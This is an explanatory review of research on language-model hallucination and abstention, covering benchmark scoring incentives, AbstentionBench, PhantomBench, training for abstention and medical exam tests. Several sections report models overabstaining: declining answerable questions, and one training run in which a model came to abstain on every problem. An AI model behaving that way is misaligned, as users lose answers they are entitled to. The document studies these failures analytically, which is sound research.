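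The full theorem subtracts a correction that can be large but shrinks as the training set grows. With perfect calibration and a 20% share of single appearances, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million training examples and about 18% for 100 million.

The result also requires δ to be small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small, because if a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities could improve its fit to the text, training would make that change. They cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after later training stages. This limits the conclusion to models that have only been pretrained. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it would be a poor model of language.

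*Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that the 2024 framework Kalai and colleagues build on has no notion of truth beyond the source of the training text. If that source is Wikipedia, a model counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all the training text is true, so a false statement cannot be grounded in it. Real training text contains many falsehoods, but they expect these to raise the error rate, so the assumption does not weaken their minimum.

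### Why testing preserves them

After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to stop it from confidently stating falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues attribute the limited success of this training to the tests developers use to measure progress.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give credit only for correct answers and none for declining. In the tenth, WildBench, a judge model scores answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a reasonable answer that contains a hallucination. They prove that declining is never the best choice under right-or-wrong grading, which is the case above where L is 0. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. They add that developers choose their data, methods and finished models partly by these scores, so developers will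 tend to prefer the model that guesses.

The arithmetic is sound, but the claim about developers needs separate evidence. A review of ten benchmarks shows how researchers grade them, but not how much those grades shaped any particular model. On FACTS Parametric, OpenAI's o4-mini usually guessed and its GPT-5 mini usually declined to answer, although the company faced much the same leaderboards with both. So even if the incentive is real, developers can evidently resist it.

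### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that test designers write a confidence target into each question. The instruction would tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer costs 3 points, a correct one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this target, but its own formula gives 3.)

The American SAT and several Indian entrance examinations have penalised wrong answers. The proposal goes further by stating the penalty openly and adding it to benchmarks that developers already care about, such as SWE-bench, a test of repairing software, instead of creating additional specialised tests of hallucination. A single model can do best at every penalty level if the penalty is stated and the model adjusts how often it declines to answer. Otherwise, a bold model does best at some levels and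 a cautious one at others. Testers can check whether a model adjusts in this way by comparing its accuracy and error rate at several penalty levels.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. For the article, they gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to find out which scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if its two answers disagree.

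Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also reduced their accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high accuracy score would leave it out. The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question, with wrong-answer penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Under these rules, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. The result at a penalty of 0 is weaker evidence, because declining to answer has no benefit there and the researchers substituted a procedure that picks the better of the two answers.

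The models were also overconfident. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, the stated rule made answering worthwhile only when an answer was more than 75% likely to be right, but a score below zero means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right.

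A model cannot reliably meet a 75% confidence target unless it can tell an answer that is 80% likely to be right from one that is 60% likely. Stated penalties would give developers a reason to train that ability, but Kalai and colleagues did not train any model this way, so it is unclear whether it would work. They describe their experiment as stylised, and they ran the models on default settings without adjusting for cost.

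Another objection is that nobody knows the right penalty. Ideally, it would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but Kalai and colleagues concede that this harm varies too much between users and tasks for that to be practical. An invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. They reply that even an arbitrary penalty is fair if the model's instructions state it, just as students accept exam rules that they know in advance.

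That reply works for comparing models in a test, but ordinary users do not state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question. The model must then infer from context how much a mistake would matter, and a test that always states the penalty does not measure this ability. A model could score well at every stated penalty and still guess freely when a user states none.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that grading answers only as correct, wrong or "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers, requests for more detail and differences in how serious errors are. In their framework, a biography with one false date gets the same grade as a biography with ten.

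Kalai and colleagues argue that even with better search, right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that accuracy can never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

### AA-Omniscience at its launch

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark whose net score penalises wrong answers. Its 6,000 questions covered 42 topics in six fields: business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. A typical question asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case (Faulkner County).

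Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to write questions from authoritative sources, then to revise or discard those that were ambiguous or relied on the wording of a source. They also tested the questions on models from several companies to make sure the final set was difficult. They published 600 questions and kept the rest private.

The test was closed-book. The models were instructed to give only the answer, and to say so if they did not know it or needed more context, because this was better than a wrong answer. The instructions did not include the exact penalty for a wrong answer, which was 1 point, so the test only partly follows the proposal of Kalai and colleagues.

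These are four of the launch results. Jackson and colleagues report the accuracy and hallucination rate, and the share of wrong answers is calculated from those two figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | Just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | About −6 |
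| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 39% | 81% | 49% | About −10 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, but GPT-5 gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model, had less than half GPT-5's accuracy but a better net score. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Haiku may suit systems with a search tool, because a model that can identify questions it cannot answer can pass them to the tool.

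Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues treat this as a limitation of the measure and suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer. Based on the figures in the table, Claude 4.1 Opus would then score about 20 points, GPT-5 about 14 and Haiku about 5. All three would still score above a model that declined every question, and GPT-5 would overtake Haiku.

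Scoring "I don't know" as zero is reasonable, however, if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good. In that case, a model with a negative score leaves its user worse off than not asking. No real model answered "I don't know" to every question. The most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

A model can also get a high net score while guessing often. Shortly after the launch, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that the model had taken the lead with 13 points and was 14 percentage points more accurate than Grok 4. These figures imply that it answered about 53% of questions correctly and 40% incorrectly. Gemini 3 Pro led because of its higher accuracy, despite a hallucination rate of roughly 85%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to most of the questions it did not get right, rather than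 declining to answer.

The benchmark has other limits. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. Because GPT-5 wrote the questions, their wording might suit OpenAI's models. The overall score also hides differences between fields. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, Grok 4 in health and science, and GPT-5.1 in business.

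### Version 1.1 and the cost of a wrong answer

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released a revised version with 3,000 questions. It removed questions that no longer distinguished between models, so most models score lower on the new version and the two versions are not directly comparable. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that, across 86 models, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. If developers had trained their models on the public questions, the public scores should have been higher.

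Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Carbon is next at 11%. The remaining figures follow from the formulas:

- Fable 5.1 has a net score 22 points below its accuracy, so about 22% of its answers are wrong. It fails to get 32% of the questions right, and 22 out of 32 is a hallucination rate of about 69%.
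- Carbon's net score and hallucination rate together imply about 59% correct answers and 5% wrong ones.
- Argon is not among the three highest net scores, so its own can be no higher than about 46. With a hallucination rate of 4%, this means that its accuracy is at most about 48%, with about 2% of its answers wrong.

If Argon's accuracy is at that upper limit, it has the same net score as Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 gives about eleven times as many wrong answers. The models tie only when L is 1. The table gives 100 times the average score per question.

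| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon, if 48% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 | 48 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 2 | 44 | 42 |
| 9 | −130 | 14 | 30 |

Fable 5.1 is preferable to Argon until L reaches 1, above which Argon is preferable. If Argon's accuracy is below 48%, this threshold rises, and at 40% it would be about 1.4. Carbon overtakes Fable 5.1 once the penalty for a wrong answer is about half the credit for a correct one, and Argon overtakes Carbon only when L reaches about 4.

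A historian collecting leads to check in an archive loses little from a wrong one, so Fable 5.1 would suit her best. A lawyer's assistant who copies answers straight into a contract would be better off with Argon, despite having to look up more than half of the answers elsewhere. Kalai and colleagues think the net score's 50% threshold is not right for every use but is arguably better than the 0% threshold that accuracy implies.

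The table's scores are based on the assumption that each model would give the same answers whatever the penalty. The models' instruction didn't mention a penalty, and a model told that it would lose 9 points for a wrong answer would probably decline more often, as the four models in the *Nature* experiment did. Fable 5.1's score of −130 therefore describes its default behaviour, and the model might do much better if a user stated the penalty.

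Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, scores accuracy and hallucination rate separately instead of using the net score. AA-Omniscience contributes up to 15 of the index's 100 points, 10 for accuracy and 5 for a low hallucination rate, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Carbon earns about 10.4 points under this formula, Argon at most 9.6 and Fable 5.1 about 8.4, so Fable 5.1 falls behind Argon despite having the same net score. A model that declined every question would earn 5 points for its hallucination rate of 0%, slightly more than the 4.9 GPT-5 would earn with its launch figures.

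## Questions that have no answer

Every question in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience has an answer, so a model that declines one has usually failed to recall it. People also ask questions that have no answer, such as in which year Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize, when she won only two. Penalties for wrong answers discourage guessing on both kinds of question, but detecting that a question has no answer is a different task from detecting that the model can't recall one.

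### Two reasons to abstain

Developers often handle both cases with a single number, the model's confidence in its answer. A model gives a probability to each piece of text it writes, and if the average probability is low, the system withholds the answer.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether a model's confidence can predict both whether its answer is right and whether the question has an answer at all. Five small models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, each answered up to 300 questions from the SelfAware dataset, half of them unanswerable. Wagner compared confidence with the models' hidden states, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a question, and trained a separate simple classifier on each signal for each of the two predictions.

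The table shows the range of results across the five models. Each figure is the probability that the classifier ranks a random question from one group above a random question from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column comes from CREPE, a set of real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false assumption.

| Signal | Right or wrong answer | Answerable or unanswerable (SelfAware) | Sound or false assumption (CREPE) |
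|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Hidden states | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Words of the question alone | Not tested | 0.87 | 0.59 |

The models' confidence was a reasonable guide to whether an answer was right, but it was little help in identifying unanswerable questions. The models answered questions with false assumptions about as confidently as sound ones. A system that relies on a confidence threshold will therefore let through many answers to unanswerable questions.

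The hidden states did much better, but the scores of 0.97 to 0.99 overstate how well the models recognise unanswerable questions. SelfAware's unanswerable questions come from different sources than its answerable ones and often concern different subjects, so a classifier given only the words of each question scored 0.87. On CREPE, where both groups of questions come from the same forum, the wording was less of a clue and the hidden states scored only about 0.7.

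When asked directly whether a question's assumption was sound, the models scored no higher than 0.67. Instructing a model to check assumptions also made it challenge sound ones as well as false ones. Wagner then used the hidden states to decide when to give that instruction, which tripled the share of challenges that were justified.

Using separate thresholds for the two reasons also let an 8-billion-parameter model give 75% of its correct answers, compared with 31% under a single confidence threshold with the same limits on both kinds of error. The models tested were small. The method is mainly useful to developers, because most users of commercial models cannot inspect hidden states.

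### Six kinds of unanswerable question

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta, is the broadest test of this ability. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison, and groups the unanswerable questions into six scenarios. The example about the dog comes from the paper, and the others are illustrations.

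| Scenario | Why a definite answer is inappropriate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer, and more detail would not help | How many deep-sea species remain undiscovered? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Why did Australia move its capital to Sydney? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training | Who is the current world chess champion? |
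| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views or experience | Is Rome more beautiful than Paris? |
| Underspecified context | The situation lacks a necessary detail | How much prednisone should a dog get at 5 mg per kg, if the owner does not give its weight? |
| Underspecified intent | The user's meaning is unclear | When did the war end? |

The nurse's question about Tarvolin has an underspecified context, because the dose depends on whether the patient has kidney disease. Stale questions differ slightly from the rest because they have answers, which a model with web search could find. Abstaining on a stale question therefore indicates missing knowledge.

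Kirichenko and colleagues made three of the datasets by deleting information from mathematics and science problems. For example, a problem might be "Anna has 12 apples and gives away 5. How many does she have left?" Deleting the first sentence leaves only the question, and the model should then point out that information is missing.

The researchers count a reply as an abstention if it avoids a direct answer. It may express uncertainty, point out what is wrong with the question, or answer only the part that has an answer. A judge model makes this decision, and it was 88% accurate on a sample that people had labelled. They then calculate two measures:

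abstention recall = unanswerable questions declined ÷ all unanswerable questions

abstention precision = unanswerable questions declined ÷ all questions declined

Suppose a test has 100 unanswerable questions and 100 answerable ones, and a model declines to answer 60 of the unanswerable questions and 15 of the answerable ones. Its recall is 60%, and its precision is 80% because 60 of its 75 abstentions were appropriate. The models in the study generally had high precision, so Kirichenko and colleagues concentrated on recall.

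### The effects of size and reasoning training

Recall varied widely between datasets. Models abstained on nearly every question in one set with unknown answers, but almost never on MediQ, a set of medical cases with missing details. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall, even though larger models usually score higher on ordinary benchmarks.

Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers, made models less likely to abstain from questions that have no answer. This additional training is mostly on mathematics, science and programming. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, so the additional training was the main difference within each pair. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They often invented the missing information,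 even in mathematics, and sometimes expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite answer.

The likely cause is the way developers reward reasoning models during training. They often train these models on problems whose answers a program can check, and reward only correct answers, so the training does not reward a model for recognizing that a problem has no answer. In a separate series of models released after successive stages of training, recall also fell after the stage that used such rewards.

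However, 24% is an average over only two pairs, and the models tested, such as GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3, are now old. The study is good evidence that training for correct answers can make models worse at abstaining, but it can't establish whether current reasoning models have the same problem.

### Invented names and obscure ones

Invented names are another way to test abstention. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (June 2026) published 62,411 terms and names that appear to refer to nothing. They made them by recombining parts of real ones. For example, they joined parts of "enteric" and "macromolecule" to make "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to make "entermolecule chemistry". They discarded any that appeared in a text collection of more than two trillion word pieces.

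Any definite information about something that does not exist is false, so the grader needs no reference answers. PhantomBench's hallucination rate is the share of replies in which the model did not abstain.

Six widely used open-weight models hallucinated at an average rate of 16.2% when asked whether a thing existed and 33.4% when asked what it meant. The second question assumes that the thing exists, and the models often answered as if it did. Across all question types, the rate was 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

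These rates do not count some errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which models had abstained, and 11 of those replies contained false information about something related. A model may correctly abstain when asked about a conference that does not exist, and then describe a similar one that does not exist either.

Users rarely ask about concepts that researchers have invented, but Jung and Gonen argue that these are a good proxy for rare concepts, such as an uncommon disease. Rare concepts are much harder to test because reliable information about them is scarce. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and subset, abstention rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare concepts, but only 0.322 with those for common ones.

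An experiment by Fan and colleagues, separate from the main HalluHard benchmark, seems to conflict with this. They gave models 350 questions about invented items and obscure real ones, and the models declined to answer more often when the item was invented. If invented names are easier to recognise as unfamiliar, a test that uses only invented names could make models look more careful than they are.

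Both findings can be true, because two rates can be correlated across models even when one is always lower. Suppose three models decline 90%, 60% and 30% of questions about invented concepts, and 60%, 40% and 20% of questions about rare ones. The correlation is perfect, yet every model declines questions about rare concepts a third less often. PhantomBench may therefore help predict which models will be more cautious about rare concepts, but not how often they will decline to answer.

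A plausible reason for the difference in level is that a model may have read a few sentences about an obscure disease, enough to make its name familiar but not enough to answer questions about it. An invented name would be unfamiliar. In a small test by Wagner, one model's confidence separated questions about invented countries from questions about well-known real ones with a score of 0.90, far better than on SelfAware or CREPE. A lower abstention rate on obscure items is also not always a fault, because some of the answers are correct.

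### Why the results on reasoning conflict

Findings on reasoning also conflict. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, GPT-5.2 declined more often with reasoning than without it, contrary to what AbstentionBench would suggest. In Jung and Gonen's tests, reasoning models generally had higher hallucination rates than the other models, but gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, did better when it reasoned for longer. Its hallucination rate on questions about the meaning of invented terms fell from 55% at the low reasoning setting to 41% at the medium one. That improvement is uncertain because the model often ran out of space before answering at the medium setting, and the figures exclude those attempts.

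The results conflict partly because "reasoning" refers to two different things. The 24% drop in AbstentionBench comes from comparing models before and after reasoning training, which changes their parameters. The GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-20b comparisons vary how an already trained model uses its time when answering. Training could make a model less likely to abstain, and the same model could still benefit from more time on each question.

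When Kirichenko and colleagues gave a reasoning model more time, its accuracy improved but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The effect of extra time may depend on the type of question. Extra time lets a model fill in a number missing from a mathematics problem and continue, but with an unfamiliar name it may only confirm that the model can retrieve nothing about it. Differences in how companies train their models may also matter, but companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to check.

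Model size also has an irregular effect on abstention. Among the Qwen 3 models that Jung and Gonen tested, abstention generally improved up to 14 billion parameters and then got worse. On questions about place, such as where an invented event or organisation was located, the 14-billion-parameter model gave an answer 16% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter model 43%.

### Training a model to abstain

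If rewards for correct answers discourage abstention, developers can change the rewards. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, did this with a small model of 3 billion parameters. They first trained it on worked examples, including some in which the right response was to decline, and then let it attempt problems and rewarded the results. About 30% of these problems were unanswerable. Apart from a point for using the correct format, the rewards were as follows:

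| Model's reply | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | Not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", with a correct account of what is missing | −1 | 1 |

On the researchers' own test, the model declined 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4% before training. The share of answerable questions it declined rose slightly, from 18.8% to 20.4%. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, declined 52.2% of the unanswerable questions.

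The improvement is less dramatic than it appears. Much of it came from showing the model what was wanted, since five examples in the prompt raised the untrained model's figure to 59.2%. The test also draws on the same datasets as some of the training examples. On a benchmark the researchers did not use in training, the figure rose from 30.0% to 40.1%.

Including unanswerable questions in training also limited the gain in accuracy. Abstain-R1 answered 57.2% of answerable questions correctly, up from 48.8% for the original model. When Liang and colleagues repeated the training without unanswerable questions, accuracy reached 67.5%, but the model declined only 4.4% of unanswerable questions. This supports the explanation that the choice of training problems and rewards, more than reasoning itself, determines whether a model learns to abstain.

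These rewards train a model to abstain when a question has no answer, but not when it has an answer that the model can't give correctly. In the second case, a wrong guess scores 0 and "I don't know" loses a point, so the rewards favor guessing whenever the model classifies a question as answerable.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses questions that have answers the model doesn't know. Its method, GracefulRL, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and an intermediate value, c, for abstaining. If c is 0.8, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 80% likely to be right. The model learns which questions are too hard from its own successes and failures, so nobody has to label them.

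With standard training methods, this reward often fails. A weak model gets a higher reward for abstaining than for most of its attempts, so it learns to abstain more and more. Eventually it attempts so few problems that training has almost no successes to reinforce. In one experiment with c at 0.4, a model ended up abstaining on every training problem.

Arora and colleagues prevent this by changing what the training maximises:

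(1 − c) × log(probability of a correct answer) + c × log(probability of not giving a wrong one)

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the first term heavily penalises a model that stops producing correct answers. This pushes the model to keep attempting answers, while the second term still favours abstention over error.

Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model at five levels of caution, each with its own instruction, and tested it on problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. At the boldest level, where the instruction was always to attempt an answer, the model got 79.1% of the problems wrong. At the most cautious level, it gave wrong answers to 8.9%, and the share it solved fell by 3.1 percentage points. If the model never abstained at the boldest level, it solved about 21% of the problems there, and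 at the most cautious level it solved about 18% and declined about 73%. Most of the answers it withheld would have been wrong, but so were about a third of the answers it still gave.

### The same question with and without its answer

A model may abstain often on unanswerable questions because it identifies them as unanswerable, or because it declines many questions, including answerable ones. Paired designs distinguish these explanations by giving the model the same question twice, once with a valid answer available and once without.

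*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) uses this design in a benchmark named ArcticAbstain. It has 194 multiple-choice questions based on findings from Arctic research. Each question has four possible answers and a fifth option, "I abstain from answering". In one version, one of the four answers is correct. In the other, the researchers replace the correct answer with a wrong one, so abstaining is the only right choice.

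Eight models answered each version three times. The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, gives each model's approximate accuracy on the questions it attempted when the correct answer was present.

| Model | Abstained, answer present | Abstained, answer removed | Difference in points | Attempted accuracy, answer present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 | 92% |
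| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 6.2 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 2.6 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 | 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 | 58% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 | 52% |

Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on 51.0% of the questions whose answer was missing, compared with 46.9% for Claude Fable 5.1. But Sonnet 5 abstained almost as often on the paired questions, where the answer was present, so its higher rate does not show that it was better at recognising a missing answer. After a correction for testing eight models at once, only Astra and Fable 5.1 showed a statistically significant change.

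The benchmark counts every abstention as a mistake when the correct answer is present. This is harsh on Astra, which was right about 92% of the time when it answered. Many of its abstentions may have occurred because it lacked knowledge of an obscure finding, and abstaining was sensible in those cases. A model without that knowledge is also unlikely to detect when the right answer has been removed.

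Missing knowledge cannot explain the whole result. Astra chose the correct answer about 34% of the time when it was available, but its abstention rate rose by only 11 points when the researchers removed that answer. If the increase came from the questions Astra had answered correctly, it chose a wrong option on about two-thirds of those questions after the removal.

Some of those options might not be wrong. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them, so Wilcox and colleagues do not know how many contain errors. The results come from a single prompt and a narrow field, so they are better evidence of large differences between models than of any model's general reliability.

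### The effect of a "none of these" option

How often a model abstains may also depend on how the test presents that choice. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues measured this in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (September 2026), using a method they call answer pooling. They combined the options from five multiple-choice questions about the same passage, each with four options, into one list of 20. The model had to match each question to an answer, using no option more than once.

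The researchers then deleted the correct answers to two of the five questions. They told the model to write "none" for any question whose answer was missing, but not how many answers were missing. The passage still contained the information, so this does not test whether a model notices a gap in a document. The false-answer rate is the share of questions without a correct option that the model answered anyway.

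Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were almost equally accurate on the questions that still had an answer, at 0.750 and 0.753. But Flash-Lite had a much higher false-answer rate, at 0.698 compared with 0.278 for Flash.

The researchers also asked the questions one at a time, with the correct option removed. In one version the instructions permitted the answer "none", and in another the list of options included a statement that none of the answers was correct. These are the false-answer rates for four of the models:

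| Model | Pooled options | Single question, "none" in instructions | Single question, "none" as an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27.8% | 17.3% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.8% | 30.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.3% | 77.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.8% | 97.5% | 45.7% |

All 11 models had their lowest false-answer rate when "none" was one of the options, but for different reasons. Most of Flash-Lite's improvement came from handling one question at a time. That made almost no difference for Qwen3-8B, whose rate fell sharply only when "none" was an option. The gap between the two Gemini models also shrank from 42 points to 12.

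When the correct answer was available, ten of the 11 models wrongly chose "none" more often with the printed option than in the pooled test. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, this error rose from 14.4% to 27.0%. A model's abstention rate therefore depends on the test format. The pooled figures are probably closer to ordinary use, where nobody lists "none of these" as a possible reply. Models also don't always use the option when it is printed, as the results for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Terra on the Arctic questions show.

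Eltahir and colleagues also pooled multiple-choice medical questions with images such as scans. They removed the correct answer from a third of the questions, and nine open-weight models still answered 96% to 100% of those questions. The models were already weak at the task, scoring 23% to 43% on the original questions. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning wherever they could, so the rates may differ in normal use. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model will reject a list of diagnoses when the right one is missing.

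### When a model abstains too much

Declining a question that the model could have answered is the opposite error, and abstention recall ignores it.

Suppose a company tests two models for its helpdesk on 1,000 questions. One model declines every question, while the other declines 60% of the unanswerable questions and 10% of the answerable ones. The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of abstention recall and abstention precision.

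| Questions in the test | Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | Answerable questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 unanswerable, 500 answerable | Declines everything | 100% | 50% | 67% | 0 |
| 500 unanswerable, 500 answerable | Selective | 60% | 86% | 71% | 450 |
| 800 unanswerable, 200 answerable | Declines everything | 100% | 80% | 89% | 0 |
| 800 unanswerable, 200 answerable | Selective | 60% | 96% | 74% | 180 |

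The model that declines every question always has the highest recall. F1 ranks the selective model above it when half the questions are answerable, but not when only a fifth are. The difference between the abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable questions, as in a paired design, does not depend on the mix of questions. The model that declines everything scores 0 points on this measure, and the selective model scores 50. A model that answers everything would also score 0, so the difference is most informative when reported with both rates.

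The same thing would happen on ArcticAbstain. Its overall accuracy counts both correct answers and appropriate abstentions, so a model that always abstained would score 50%, higher than seven of the eight real models. It would also beat all eight on abstention F1, with 0.67 compared with 0.62 for Astra.

Real models show milder forms of this problem. On PhantomBench, the models that were best at declining questions about invented concepts also tended to decline more questions about common, real ones. Liang and colleagues produced the same effect deliberately by removing the penalty for declining answerable questions. Without the penalty, their model declined 82.4% of unanswerable questions, up from 68.1%, but it also declined 36.2% of answerable ones, up from 20.4%.

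Arora and colleagues trained GracefulRL only on mathematics, yet its average abstention F1 on AbstentionBench rose from 0.472 at a low level of caution to 0.677 at the highest. An ordinary model of similar size scored 0.590. This is one of the more encouraging results, but it is hard to interpret. The model may have learned a general ability to recognise questions it should not answer, or it may have become more reluctant to answer anything, which would also raise F1 on a dataset with many unanswerable questions. The share of answerable questions it declined at each level would help to distinguish these explanations.

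## Medical questions

An exam question gives a complete description of the case and a list of answers, one of which is right, while a patient describing a symptom provides neither. A model's "medical accuracy" can refer to its exam results, the quality of its written advice, the errors in its summaries of consultations, or how well people do when they use it. The same model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

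### Multiple-choice exams

MedQA, the most widely used medical benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. A typical question describes a patient and asks for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly, with no penalty for guessing.

Models now do so well on such exams that their scores barely differ. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four models from 2025 on 793 questions from the Japanese national medical exams of 2019 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.2%, GPT-5 96.3%, Claude Opus 4.1 96.1% and Grok 4 95.6%. None of the differences between models was statistically significant. Even on the questions rated difficult, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93.2%.

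MedXpertQA is a harder benchmark, with specialist questions and up to ten options each, so a random guess is less likely to be correct. Eltahir and colleagues used its image questions in their test of missing answers, and the open-weight models did poorly even on the unaltered questions.

A high exam score is good evidence that a model has medical knowledge and can apply it to a well-described case. It doesn't show whether the model would ask about a missing detail, notice unprompted that a case is urgent, or mention everything a patient needs to do.

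### Exams with the right answer removed

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models reason through exam questions or recognise familiar patterns. They took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this new option was the correct answer in 68 of them. Six models then answered those 68 questions in their original and altered forms.

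| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 9 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% | 38 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points. The paper's text and table differ on which model had which drop, so it is unclear which lost the most.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the medical reasoning is the same. The drop could also occur because some models avoid an option such as "none of the other answers", as several did in the tests by Eltahir and colleagues. Bedi and colleagues did not include a version in which that option appeared but was wrong, so their experiment can't separate weak reasoning from reluctance to choose it.

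Removing an answer can also change the question. If a question asks for the best next step, the second-best step may become defensible once the best is removed. The clinician's check should have caught most of these cases, but the sample is small, with each of the 68 questions worth about 1.5 points. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. The two reasoning models lost the least, which suggests that working through a problem helps when choosing "none" earns credit.

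Med-HALT, a benchmark from 2023, also adapts exam questions. According to *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models*, the questions come from exams in the United States, Spain, India and Taiwan, and the benchmark tests reasoning and memory separately. In its false confidence test, the model has to judge whether a proposed answer to a question is right. Med-HALT reports accuracy and a score that deducts points for wrong answers.

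Llama 2 70B had the highest accuracy on the false confidence test, at 42.21%. The open-weight models Llama 2 and Falcon did better than GPT-3.5. All these models are now obsolete, and the scores depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, so the results are of historical interest. The test's design is still useful because doctors and patients often ask a model to confirm what they already believe.

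### False details planted in a case

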